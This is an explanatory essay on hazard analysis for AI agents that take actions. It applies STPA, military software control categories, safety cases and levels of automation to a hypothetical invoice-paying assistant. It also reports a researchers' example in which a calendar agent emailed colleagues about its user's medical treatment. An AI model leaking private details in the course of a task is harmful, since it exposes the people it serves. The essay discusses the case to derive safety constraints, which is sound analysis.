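# When AI systems act instead of advise: hazards, system boundaries and responsibility

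## What a hazard is, and where a system ends

Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect the world through people or machines. A chatbot writes an answer, and nothing follows until somebody acts on it. An AI agent also sends commands to other software, which may pay a bill, delete a file or unlock a door. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that companies deployed far more agents in 2025 than before, and that doubts about the agents' reliability and security now hold back wider use. Safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear power, has a vocabulary for such doubts. Its central terms, hazard and system, have narrower meanings than in everyday speech.

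A hypothetical company uses an AI assistant to process invoices from its suppliers. One invoice is a forgery with a real supplier's name and a fraudster's bank account number, and the assistant accepts the number. The company could have built this assistant in three ways. In design A, the assistant only advises the accounts clerk to pay 18,400 euros to the account on the invoice, and the clerk types the number into the bank's website and sends the money. In design B, the assistant fills in the payment form and the clerk approves it with one click. In design C, the assistant sends the order to the bank by itself, and the clerk may see the payment later on a statement or may never see it.

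In every design, the same error sends the money to the same account. Under A, the harm occurs only if a person makes the payment. Under B, it occurs only if a person lets the payment go ahead, and under C it occurs without anyone's involvement. Whether this difference should change what an engineer records as the hazard, or whom others hold responsible afterwards, depends on what a hazard is and which parts of the arrangement count as the system that has the hazard.

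### Model, tools and permissions

The same language model could be used in all three designs. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI system in its glossary as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter.

These other components let a model act. Programmers give the model a list of tools, which are programs that do things such as look up a supplier, send an email or order a payment. A tool call is the model's request to run one of them. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, the model only emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. In design C, then, the model writes a few lines that name the payment tool, the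 amount and the account number, and an ordinary program reads them and contacts the bank. Such programs may run on the company's own computers or, for some tools such as web search, on the model provider's, as Anthropic explains elsewhere in its documentation.

An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take several steps towards a goal. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. In each round, the model plans and decides whether to call a tool, and the tool's result becomes input for the next round. The payment assistant might look up the purchase order, compare it with the invoice, order the payment and then email the supplier. The Singapore glossary adds that an agent does this "with little to no human oversight". Whether design B counts as an agent would then depend on how closely the clerk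 looked, so it seems better to treat oversight separately.

Permissions determine which of the model's requests the surrounding software carries out. The program between the model and the bank can refuse payments above a limit, refuse payments to accounts that are not on an approved list, or wait for a clerk's approval. Designs B and C may differ only in whether the program waits for that approval, in which case nobody could tell from the model which one a company was using. It is therefore important to distinguish the developer, the organisation that builds the model, from the deployer, the one that puts it to use with particular tools and permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the capabilities its current task needs. It adds that developers cannot enforce this alone, because deployers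 control what agents can do in practice.

### Losses

The definitions of loss, system and hazard below come from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a control problem. Engineers use it widely in aviation and autonomous vehicle development, and its standard handbook is Leveson and Thomas (2018).

An STPA analysis starts by identifying losses. A loss is harm to something that stakeholders value. It can be death, injury, property damage, pollution, a failed mission, a ruined reputation or a leak of sensitive information, as long as at least one stakeholder finds it unacceptable. To list the losses, analysts name the stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. The payment assistant example has three losses: the company loses money, the supplier isn't paid on time, or either party's bank details are exposed.

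Doshi and colleagues did the same exercise for a small calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments and emails the people affected. A leak of private information is a loss because users value privacy, and a late update is a loss because the other people at a meeting value prompt notice. In their example, a leak happens without an attacker. The agent moves a work meeting because its user has an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it gives colleagues that reason in the email.

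Leveson and Thomas warn against including causes in the list of losses. "Human error" and "brake failure" are not losses, because they describe how something went wrong rather than what anybody lost. Designs A, B and C therefore share a single list, since the company loses 18,400 euros in each, whoever or whatever sent the order.

### Where the system ends

In STPA, a system consists of parts that work together towards a shared goal. Because a system is an abstraction made for a purpose, people can correctly define the same airport as different systems. An airline would include check-in counters, ramps and taxiways, while a shopkeeper in the terminal would include shops and customers. The analyst decides where to draw the system boundary, which need not follow a physical barrier. The environment is everything outside that boundary whose behaviour can still affect the system's state, which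 is the set of its relevant properties at a given moment.

Analysts can choose where to draw a system's boundary, and Leveson and Thomas give a practical rule for doing so, which is to include the parts that the system's designers have some control over. In their example, people may die if a nuclear power plant releases radioactive material while the wind is blowing towards a nearby town. The engineers can control the release but not the wind, and they may have had no say in where the town was built. The boundary therefore runs around the plant, the release is the hazard, and the wind and the town are part of the environment.

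Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), which sets out the theory behind the method, explains more openly how much depends on this choice. The designers of a chemical plant could define their hazard as the death of nearby residents. But whether residents die depends on the weather, where people live and how well the town has prepared for an emergency, and these things change. A plant that stood alone when it opened may have neighbours twenty years later, because people want to live near their jobs and land near smelly plants is cheap. So the designers do best to define the hazard as an uncontrolled release of chemicals. A local government, though, controls land use and evacuation plans, so its analyst would draw a wider boundary and find more hazards inside it and more ways to prevent them.

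The system boundary organises the analysis and also allots duties, because Leveson holds that once it is in place, designers answer only for the factors they can control. A designer could therefore draw a narrow boundary and declare everything outside it somebody else's problem. *Engineering a Safer World* partly answers this worry by arguing that narrow boundaries tend to make hazards harder to resolve. A hazard in launching a spacecraft might be resolved by changing the spacecraft, the launch pad, the procedures or the control system. A team that looks only at the spacecraft may have to make painful compromises in its design to solve a problem that a new procedure would have solved. This gives an engineering organisation a reason to look wider, but it gives less of a reason to a company that sells a single component and never pays for the rest of the system.

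What counts as "some control" also depends on who is analysing the system. The company that runs the payment assistant cannot retrain the model, but it can choose the tools, cap the payments and write the clerk's instructions. For that company the clerk is part of the system. STPA allows this, because it treats human operators like any other part of a system. The developer of the model has no influence over the clerk, so for the developer the clerk is part of the environment, along with the bank and the fraudster.

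An analyst also cannot find the hazards by studying a component alone. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of an automatic door, whose one evident hazard, when considered alone, is that it closes on someone. The same door in a building may also fail to let people out in a fire, and on a train it may open between stations. The train's designers then face a conflict, because the doors must stay shut when the train is away from a platform but must open if passengers have to evacuate there.

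### What counts as a hazard

With the boundary in place, the definition of a hazard can be exact. It is a state of the system, or a set of conditions in it, that will lead to a loss when the environment is at its worst. Leveson writes this as a small formula:

Hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ loss

If a chemical plant releases a toxic cloud and the wind carries it over empty land, the hazard has occurred without a loss. Engineers call this an incident. The release still meets the definition of a hazard because it would cause a loss in some environment, regardless of how likely that environment is.

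Leveson and Thomas set three criteria for a hazard. First, it must be a state or condition of the system as a whole, which excludes the weather and faulty parts. An aircraft too close to a mountain is a hazard in this sense, but the mountain is not, though pilots often call it one. A hydraulic leak is only a possible cause of a hazard. Second, the state must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Third, it must be a state that should be prevented. Being in flight does not qualify, even though an aircraft in flight could crash, because aircraft are meant to fly.

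The definition of a hazard deliberately leaves out the word "failure", because an accident can happen without one. The Mars Polar Lander was designed to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors in its legs detected the ground. Such legs normally give false signals when they unfold, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas point out that no component failed. With the forged invoice, too, the assistant may copy the account number correctly and every program may meet its specification, and the money still goes to the fraudster.

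The handbook provides a template to keep hazard statements uniform. Each statement names the system and the unsafe condition, and links them to the losses that may follow. Inverting the unsafe condition gives a safety constraint, which specifies what must be true to prevent the hazard.

| | System | Condition | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Aircraft | violate minimum separation standards in flight | Loss of life, damage to the aircraft, loss of the mission, loss of customer satisfaction |
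| Safety constraint | Aircraft | must satisfy minimum separation standards from other aircraft and objects | The hazard above |

Analysts using the template should keep the word "unsafe" out of the condition, because "the aircraft experiences unsafe flight" is circular. They should also group their hazards if they have more than about seven to ten. A constraint may also cover what happens when prevention fails: if aircraft come too close, something must detect it and keep them from colliding. A constraint should not prescribe a device, since that would rule out better solutions too early. Doshi and colleagues arrived at requirements of this type for the calendar agent: notification emails must leave out private information unless the user has explicitly authorised it, and the agent must promptly tell the other attendees about any change.

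Many engineers use a looser definition. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in an international electrotechnical vocabulary, uses the same words. Leveson objects to such definitions because nearly every state of a system, including that of an aircraft in flight, has the potential to do harm. The guide's idea of harm is also narrower than an STPA loss. It covers people's health, property and the environment, so a leak of a supplier's bank details would be hard to fit in. The looser definition has the advantage of needing no boundary, though this suits a bottle of acid better than a payment assistant. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts STPA for AI, combines the two approaches. It describes hazards as system states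 that could be a potential source of harm, but keeps the rule that analysts define them for a particular boundary. For example, a firm repairing a roof can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's.

### Control actions

After identifying losses and hazards, an STPA analyst draws the system as a set of control loops. A thermostat, for example, has a goal, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees. A sensor provides feedback, which the thermostat uses to update its process model, a stored picture of the room's state. When the model shows that the room is too cold, the thermostat issues a control action, a command that changes the state of the thing it controls, in this case by turning on the heating. People can also be controllers, and the handbook describes pilots in the same terms. For each control action, the analyst then asks when it would lead to a hazard and why a controller might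 issue it then.

In the payment example, the order to the bank is a control action, and the three designs differ in how much of it the software performs. The process model is wrong in all three, because a database lists the fraudster's account as the supplier's or the clerk believes it is.

### Safety cases

Engineers who have analysed a system's hazards must still convince others that it is fit for use. In many industries they do so with a safety case, which the British Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument has to show that the system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, takes this standard as its starting point. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety* that one needs a precise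 claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument that links the two. For design C, the claim might be that the assistant pays only accounts that the company has verified. Test results would be evidence, and the argument would have to explain why good results on test invoices justify confidence about next month's real ones.

British regulators formally introduced the safety case for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers in these fields start the safety case when development begins and revise it until the system goes out of service.

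A safety case makes a claim about a given system in a given environment, so it assumes that someone has drawn the system's boundary and that the boundary will not change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption as the weak point in applying the method to AI. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power could rely on well-specified boundaries, stable architectures and known ways of failing. A company that builds on another firm's language model often cannot freeze the version it has tested, because the provider may update the model without notice. The accounts department that approved design C in March may be running a different model in April, with the same tools and access to the bank.

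## How to tell advice from action

Design A of the payment assistant gives advice and design C acts, but design B is harder to place because the software does everything except one click. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, has a finer scale. It sorts software functions into five control categories according to how much the software controls and what could stop it in time.

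Engineers normally rate a risk by how severe and how probable the harm is. For a pump or a valve, they can estimate the probability from past failures. Most software serves a single application and has no comparable record, so under the standard engineers instead consider severity and how much control the software has. The wording of the categories comes from the Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010), which combines older definitions with new ones for unmanned vehicles and networks of connected systems.

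### The five control categories

Suppose a chemical plant has a reactor that injures workers if it overheats. Software is in Category 1, "autonomous", if it controls equipment and nothing can detect an error and step in safely before the accident. A program that runs the cooling valve is in this category if the reactor overheats within a second or two of a wrong command.

The same program would be in category 2, "semi-autonomous", if the reactor heated up slowly and a separate device could flood it with coolant in time. Software that only displays information is also in category 2 if an operator must respond immediately with a predetermined action. One example is an alarm that signals the operator to open the emergency valve.

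In category 3, "redundant fault tolerant", the software issues a command that someone or something else must complete, and several independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition. For example, the plant's program might request less cooling, but the change takes effect only when an operator confirms it. Software that supplies information for critical decisions also belongs in category 3 if it has the same kind of backup. Category 4, "influential", covers software that supplies information operators use in their decisions but need not act on to avoid an accident, such as a chart of how efficiently the reactor has run this month. Software in category 5, "no safety impact", such as a program that prints the canteen menu, does not control safety-significant equipment, and it does not supply or pass on safety-significant information.

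The standard puts the alarm one step below software that nobody can stop, whereas a simple split between software that acts and software that informs would group it with the efficiency chart. The alarm cannot operate a valve, but if it fails to sound or sounds late, the reactor overheats even if nobody makes a further mistake. According to a note in the standard, the time available "does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. The wording is odd and may be a mistake, but taken literally it means that the operator has no time to spare.

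However, the categories don't quite measure human involvement. The standard uses the term "control entity" for whoever can step in, but its glossary doesn't define the term, and the independent safety mechanisms in category 2 need not be people. A reactor with no staff but an excellent automatic shutdown could be in category 2.

### From category to required rigour

The standard has four levels of severity. An accident is Catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and Critical if it could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. It is Marginal if it could injure someone enough to miss work or cost at least $100,000, and Negligible below that. Engineers combine the severity with the control category to find a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 calls for the most work.

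| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If overheating at the plant could put three workers in hospital, the severity is Critical. For a valve program in category 1, engineers must then analyse the requirements, the architecture, the design and the code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. In category 2 they may leave out the analysis of the code, and in category 3 that of the design as well. Category 4 requires only some safety-specific testing, and category 5 requires nothing once safety engineers have confirmed that the software belongs there. (The category 4 entry is slightly awkward, since the standard describes such information as "safety-related",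 a term that its glossary reserves for the two lower severities.)

Categories 1 and 2 differ only in the Critical column, so if the accident could kill someone, the alarm needs the same analysis and testing as a program that runs the valve with nobody able to intervene.

According to the handbook, an index of 1 means that the software needs more effort, not that the design is unacceptable. The matrix is meant to direct limited money and staff to the software with the most control over dangerous equipment. The handbook also recommends using the index early, while designers can still reduce the work by giving the software less autonomy. At the strictest of three levels of rigour in a sample plan, developers aim to test nearly every branch of the code, testers deliberately inject faults, and someone independent of the developers runs the safety-critical integration tests. If a project skips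 the tasks for index 1, it must record a high risk, and its manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting that risk.

These tasks are poorly suited to language models. Engineers can read the program that sends the payment order, but the model that chose the account consists of billions of numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) describes how the size, opacity and randomness of machine learning systems make it hard to trace requirements to the trained model. Index 1 can still indicate how much assurance such a system should have, even where nobody knows how to analyze its code.

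### Extending the categories to digital actions

The standard's categories were written for control of hardware, so applying them to payments, emails and deleted files extends them. It defines a hazard in terms of death, injury, illness and damage to property or the environment. It defines monetary loss as the sum of items such as repairs, cleanup, injuries and fines, which do not obviously include money sent to a fraudster. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) drew on safety standards for machinery, medical devices and defence, and found that much of this literature also does not address risks without direct physical harm.

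The extension has some precedent. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) lists the five categories as relevant to AI and autonomy software, though it too concerns aerospace systems. The standard may also change. Its current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), amends the 2012 text. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had identified 62 gaps and was considering whether to revise or replace the standard.

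If "hardware" may include a bank account, design C belongs in category 1 when the transfer is immediate and final, and in category 2 when the bank holds each new payment long enough for an independent check to stop it. Design A is in category 4 because no forged invoice gets paid if the clerk ignores the advice. Design B resembles category 3 because a clerk must complete the command, but that category also requires redundant, independent safeguards. The clerk's click alone does not provide them, so a cautious analyst would put design B without added safeguards in category 2.

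These distinctions don't change the work required for the single forged invoice. A loss of 18,400 euros is Negligible on the standard's scale, which was built around military equipment, and the matrix gives index 4 to categories 1 to 4 in that column. A small company might disagree that the loss is negligible. It would have to set its own money bands and ask how many forged invoices the assistant could pay before anyone noticed.

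### Who chooses and who carries out

Human factors research starts instead from the work that people and machines share. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide that work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. The paper also warns that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them.

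In all three payment designs, the assistant handles the first two stages. The clerk makes the choice in designs A and B but carries it out only in A. In design C, the software does both.

The stages also show why physical involvement is a poor sign of whether software is giving advice. If a manager orders the clerk to type in whatever the assistant recommends, the clerk still makes the payment by hand, as in design A, but no longer chooses anything. The arrangement is therefore a version of design C.

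Researchers also distinguish levels of automation in choosing and carrying out an action. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, which Parasuraman and his colleagues later built on. At levels 1 to 4, people take an active part in the decision. At level 5, the machine acts once the operator consents, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes. Higher levels reduce the operator's role further. The change from level 5 to level 6 may appear on screen as only a different button label, but it means the machine now acts if the operator does nothing.

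*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a newer scale based on the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles and requires stricter governance as autonomy rises. These scales are useful for designing a product but less suited to deciding whether somebody could have prevented a particular harm, because the same agent may need approval for payments but not for emails.

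### A test for a human intermediary

A human intermediary is a person whose decision must come between the system's output and the harm. Two questions establish whether there is one:

1. Must a person make a decision before the harmful state can exist?
2. Does that person have the time, the information and the authority to decide otherwise?

If both answers are yes, the system is giving advice with respect to that harm. Otherwise, an analyst should treat the output as an action, even if it consists only of words.

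The question about necessity comes from the difference between consent and veto. *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) proposes a technique that helps answer it. A fault tree is a diagram that traces how combinations of events lead to an accident. Smith assumes that the software always fails, by setting its failure probability to 1, and examines how this affects the accident at the top of the tree. For the payment assistant, an analyst would assume that the assistant accepts every forged invoice and that the clerk does nothing. The money would then leave in design C but not in designs A or B.

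The criteria of time, information and authority come from comparing the reactor alarm with the better-protected information in category 3. An operator who hears the alarm must respond immediately, may have no other source of information, and has a predetermined action to perform. The operator is therefore closer to a part of the mechanism than to a judge of it. The silent alarm also fails on necessity, because the reactor can overheat without anyone making a decision.

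In design B, whether the clerk is a human intermediary depends on what the form shows and whether the clerk is free to reject the payment. If the form shows only the supplier's name and the amount, the clerk cannot tell that the account is new. If it shows the new account number beside the one on file, and the clerk may reject the payment without having to justify the delay to a manager, the clerk is a human intermediary. The test is whether a person has the opportunity to stop a harm. How often people use that opportunity is a separate, empirical question, and courts draw the line between advice and action for their own purposes.

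An analyst has to apply the test to one harm at a time. Engineers following the military procedure in *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) likewise identify a hazard before determining how much control the software has over it. Time and information are also matters of degree, so the test will leave some borderline cases. In those cases, it seems safer to assume that there is no intermediary, since assuming there is one means counting on a safeguard that may not exist.

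### Hard cases

A person asks a chatbot for a script to free up disk space, pastes it into a terminal unread, and loses a folder of photographs. The user ran the script, and had plenty of time and full authority to decide whether to do so. Whether the script was advice or an action therefore depends on whether the user had the information to make that decision. A programmer who could have understood the script in a minute had the information and didn't use it, so the script was advice that the programmer failed to check. Someone who cannot read code could decide whether to run a script but not whether to delete photographs, so for that user the script was an action.

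A company that sells a coding assistant to the general public should therefore analyse its scripts as actions, while one that sells only to professional programmers has better grounds for calling them advice. The user-role scale gives a different result. Feng and colleagues place an agent that suggests code in the user's editor at the lowest level of autonomy because the user remains in charge of the work, regardless of how well they understand the code.

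Now suppose the payment assistant announces each payment and sends it after ten seconds unless the clerk objects. If the clerk is at lunch, the money leaves anyway. No human decision is necessary, so this is an action. Official definitions in other fields are consistent with this. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop (2023), includes weapons that operators can override, provided the weapon can select and engage targets without their further input. (The 2023 version dropped the word "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it defines an operator as a person.) The European aviation regulator, EASA, likewise has a level for "overridable automatic decision-making and action implementation", which it labels "More Autonomous AI".

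A veto can still be useful, and a longer delay makes it a better safeguard. With ten days instead of ten seconds, the clerk could telephone the supplier, and the company could argue for control category 2 instead of 1. But the payment would still not be advice, because it would go out even if nobody looked at it.

Advice may also have no human reader. A developer might sell an assistant that only writes "genuine" or "suspicious" next to each invoice, and a customer might connect it to a program that pays everything marked "genuine". The assistant has no payment tool, but its output triggers payments as surely as in design C. An analyst has to trace the output until it reaches either a person's decision or the harmful state.

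The word "user" can hide this problem, since Feng and colleagues define a user as the human or AI that makes the initial request. In their example, a person puts a medical question to a chatbot, which consults a specialised medical agent and so becomes that agent's user. The person may be a human intermediary if the chatbot passes on the answer, but there would be no human intermediary if the chatbot ordered medicine by itself. The military standard addresses part of this problem by instructing engineers to re-evaluate the control categories of older software when it becomes part of a larger network of systems. An assistant that previously gave advice may now be acting, even if its code has not changed.

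Whether a persuasive email counts as advice or action must be judged separately for each harm. Suppose the assistant emails a customer, wrongly says that the company has changed its bank, and asks for payment to a new account. Sending the email is an action, and if the email also reveals someone's private details, as the calendar agent's did, the leak occurs without any decision by the reader. But the customer loses money only if they decide to pay.

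Whether the customer could have decided otherwise depends largely on what else the customer knew. Persuasion alone does not remove a human intermediary, since a customer persuaded by a salesman still decides whether to buy. But this email supplied the false information the customer relied on. A customer who has the company's telephone number and an old invoice with a different account number can check the email. A first-time buyer who knows the company only through its emails has no way to check, so the email should count as an action on that buyer's money.

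Blanket approval given in advance is perhaps the easiest case to get wrong. A manager may authorise the assistant to pay every invoice under 20,000 euros, or a clerk may tick a box to stop the program from asking again. A person has made a decision before the harm, and no payment could occur without it. The manager also had time and authority but lacked information, because the forged invoice had not yet arrived. The manager limited the loss on any one invoice but did not judge the account number on the forged one.

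Weapons policy similarly counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator chooses to activate it. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires testing that gives sufficient confidence that such weapons will complete their engagements within a period and an area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. Advance approval likewise sets limits, and somebody must show that the system will keep to them.

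Approval in advance can pass the test if it is specific enough. For example, a clerk might approve a payment on Monday of 18,400 euros to a stated account, to be made on Friday. The clerk has seen these details and can compare them with the company's records, so the clerk is a human intermediary as long as the assistant cannot change the account number before Friday.

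## How hazard statements change when the AI carries out the action

Designs A, B and C of the payment assistant share one list of losses, but their hazards may differ. A hazard statement for design A might describe what the assistant tells the clerk, while one for design C might describe where the money goes. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) sums up this change in a heading: "Tool use turns model mistakes into state changes." It describes a move from the risk of wrong information to the risk of harmful action, in which a small misreading can end up altering data or permissions. It is a perspective paper and doesn't derive the change from a definition of a hazard, but the change can be partly derived that way.

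### From control to hazard

The argument has five steps:

1. A hazard is a state that a system's designers can control and should prevent.
2. The designers of an adviser control what it tells people, but not what people then do.
3. The hazard of an adviser is therefore a state of its output, such as "the assistant presents an unverified account as verified".
4. The designers of a system that acts also control the effect, because the system's own command produces it.
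5. The hazard of an acting system is therefore an effect, such as "money is committed to an account the supplier does not own".

Leveson and Thomas's handbook tells analysts to confine hazards to things that the system's designers and operators can control or manage. It is less obvious whether an adviser's designers control what people do with its advice. A persuasive recommendation may affect the clerk a great deal, but the handbook distinguishes influence from control. Control in this sense requires authority and a purpose, but not obedience. Pilots who declare an emergency trigger a response from air traffic control but have no authority over it. Air traffic control has authority over pilots, even though pilots may refuse an instruction if following it would make the flight unsafe.

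The assistant in design A has no authority over the clerk unless a manager has ordered the clerk to enter whatever the assistant recommends. In that case, each recommendation is a control action that the clerk carries out.

The word "verified" also needs a definition. It could mean that someone at the company has called the supplier on a known number and confirmed the account. The hazard in design A then depends on what the company knows, while the hazard in design C depends on who owns the account. If the supplier really has changed its bank but nobody has called, an assistant that presents the new account as verified creates the hazard in design A, even though the clerk's payment will reach the supplier. In design C, paying that account would not be the hazard as written, though a careful company would still forbid it.

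*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) analyses an AI system that only gives information. (STAMP is the theory of accidents on which STPA is based.) In its invented example, an intelligence agency has legal access to suspects' chat groups and uses an AI agent to flag conversations in which someone is planning a bombing. The agency's human staff then decide what to do. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an "unidentified bombing threat". This hazard is a gap in what the agency knows, as expected from the argument.

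However, this analysis places the people who receive the flags inside the system, as part of the controlled process, while other people sample flagged and unflagged chats and adjust the AI. The hazard still concerns information, because the bombers are outside the boundary and no part of the system sets off the bomb. The form of a hazard statement therefore depends both on where the boundary runs and on whether some part of the system produces the harmful effect. If the AI could send armed police to an address by itself, the unidentified threat would remain a hazard, but the analyst would have to add another, such as police storming the home of someone who was joking.

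### The three designs side by side

The table below applies the argument to the payment assistant and covers only the hazard from false account numbers. The system boundary contains the assistant and its tools, which is where a company that sold the assistant might draw it.

| | Design A: recommends | Design B: prepares a payment for approval | Design C: pays by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | The company loses money, the supplier isn't paid on time, or bank details leak | The same | The same |
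| Hazard | The assistant presents an unverified account as verified | A payment to an unverified account awaits approval, with nothing on the form to mark the account as unverified | Money is committed to an account the supplier does not own |
| Constraint that prevents the hazard | The assistant must present an account as verified only if someone has confirmed it with the supplier | The form must mark every account that nobody has confirmed | The system must not commit money to an account the supplier does not own |
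| Constraint if the hazard occurs | The assistant must correct its advice before the clerk pays | The assistant must withdraw the form before the clerk approves it | The system must detect the error and recall the payment |
| Last control action | The clerk enters and sends the payment | The clerk clicks to approve | The assistant orders the payment |

In design B, the clerk's click is the last control action, even though software then sends the order to the bank. The handbook treats such software as part of the control path, the equipment that carries a command from a controller to the thing it controls. Analysts check whether equipment on this path, such as a wire or a website, could garble the command, but the equipment doesn't decide anything.

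The constraints for design A are easier to meet than those for design C. In design A, the assistant only advises, so it can meet its constraint by marking an account as unverified whenever there is doubt. In design C, a label is of little use because nobody has to read it before the money leaves. The assistant must hold the payment instead, which may delay payment to a genuine supplier, and that delay is also on the list of losses.

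*Engineering a Safer World* points out that doing nothing is safe in most technical systems. For example, a missile that nobody launches does no damage. Medicines are different, because a patient may die from taking a drug or from going without it. Similarly, paying an invoice and not paying it can both cause harm. The clerk weighs these two risks in designs A and B, but in design C somebody has to build that judgement into the software.

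### Unsafe control actions in design C

The next step in STPA is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context under worst-case environmental conditions. A controller may fail to give a needed command, give one it should not, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue one for too long or stop it too soon. Leveson and Thomas hold that a command can be unsafe only in these ways. Inverting each unsafe command gives a constraint on the controller, just as inverting a hazard gives a constraint on the system.

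| Type | Unsafe control action | Resulting hazard | Constraint on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant does not order payment when a genuine invoice falls due | A genuine invoice is overdue | It must order payment of genuine invoices by their due date |
| Wrongly given | The assistant orders payment of an invoice when the supplier does not own the account on it | Money is committed to an account the supplier does not own | It must not order payment to such an account |
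| Mistimed | The assistant orders payment to a new account before the supplier has confirmed the change | The same | It must wait for the supplier's confirmation |
| Wrong duration | The assistant keeps monthly payments to a cleaning firm running after the contract has ended | Money is committed that the company does not owe | It must end the payments when the contract ends |

Two of the hazards in this table, the overdue invoice and the money the company does not owe, are new. According to the handbook, if an unsafe control action leads to no hazard on the list, the list may be incomplete, and the analyst goes back and adds to it.

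A full analysis would have several entries for wrongly given commands, because a payment order can have the wrong amount or direction as well as the wrong recipient. The assistant might order a payment of 184,000 euros instead of 18,400. It might also pay a credit note, which records money the supplier owes the company, as if it were an invoice.

Duration matters only for commands that continue over time. An order for a single payment has no duration, so the analyst would enter "not applicable" for the forged invoice. The command for monthly payments has a duration if the assistant has to keep them going. If the assistant sends one command to start the payments and another to stop them, the analysis records payments that ran too long as a stop command that came too late.

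The contexts in the table are facts about the world, not the assistant's beliefs. An analyst using this method would be wrong to write that the assistant pays "when it mistakenly believes that the account is the supplier's", because a mistaken belief is only one possible cause of the payment. The analyst asks later why a controller might give the unsafe command. It may have received false information, misread or ignored correct information, received the information too late, or had no way to get it. In the forged invoice case, the assistant receives a false account number, and the design may give the supplier no way to contradict it.

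In designs A and B, STPA attributes the unsafe payment orders to the clerk, because it treats human controllers the same way as software. The analysis still includes the assistant's error as a cause of the unsafe command, since the error explains why the clerk had false information. In design C, the assistant gives the unsafe command itself.

### A calendar agent without an attacker

An AI system that acts can cause a loss even without a criminal like the one in the forged invoice case. The calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues analysed in January 2026 did so. It has three tools, for listing events, changing an event and sending an email.

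The agent asked its user whether to move the clashing work meeting from noon to 3 pm, and the user agreed. The agent then emailed colleagues and told them about the user's medical treatment.

Before the leak, the user made a decision about the meeting time, but nobody asked the user about the wording of the email. The rescheduling therefore had a human intermediary, but the leak did not. None of the tools malfunctioned. Doshi and colleagues argue that the risks of agents come less from single tool calls than from combinations of them. Here, reading a calendar and sending an email are both harmless until private text passes from one to the other.

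The researchers derived requirements from losses by looking for system behaviour that could lead to each loss, such as including private information in an email. They then considered which losses were important enough to address. One requirement is to keep private information out of notifications and limit them to the event's time, location, title and description. The other is to notify attendees promptly of any change.

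Both requirements concern what the agent does to other people. If the agent only drafted the email, the leak would depend on the user's decision to send it. An analyst could then write the hazard as a draft that contains private details without flagging them.

A language model may interpret such requirements differently on different occasions, and nobody can verify in advance that it will meet them. Doshi and colleagues therefore refined them into rules about tool calls, which a program outside the agent can enforce. The first rule bars the agent from emailing any details of an event to people who are not attending it. It also requires the agent to withhold anything derived from private information from at least the same people, because the agent could reveal the treatment without copying the title, for instance by mentioning a visit to a clinic. The second rule requires the agent to follow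 each change to an event directly with one email to every attendee.

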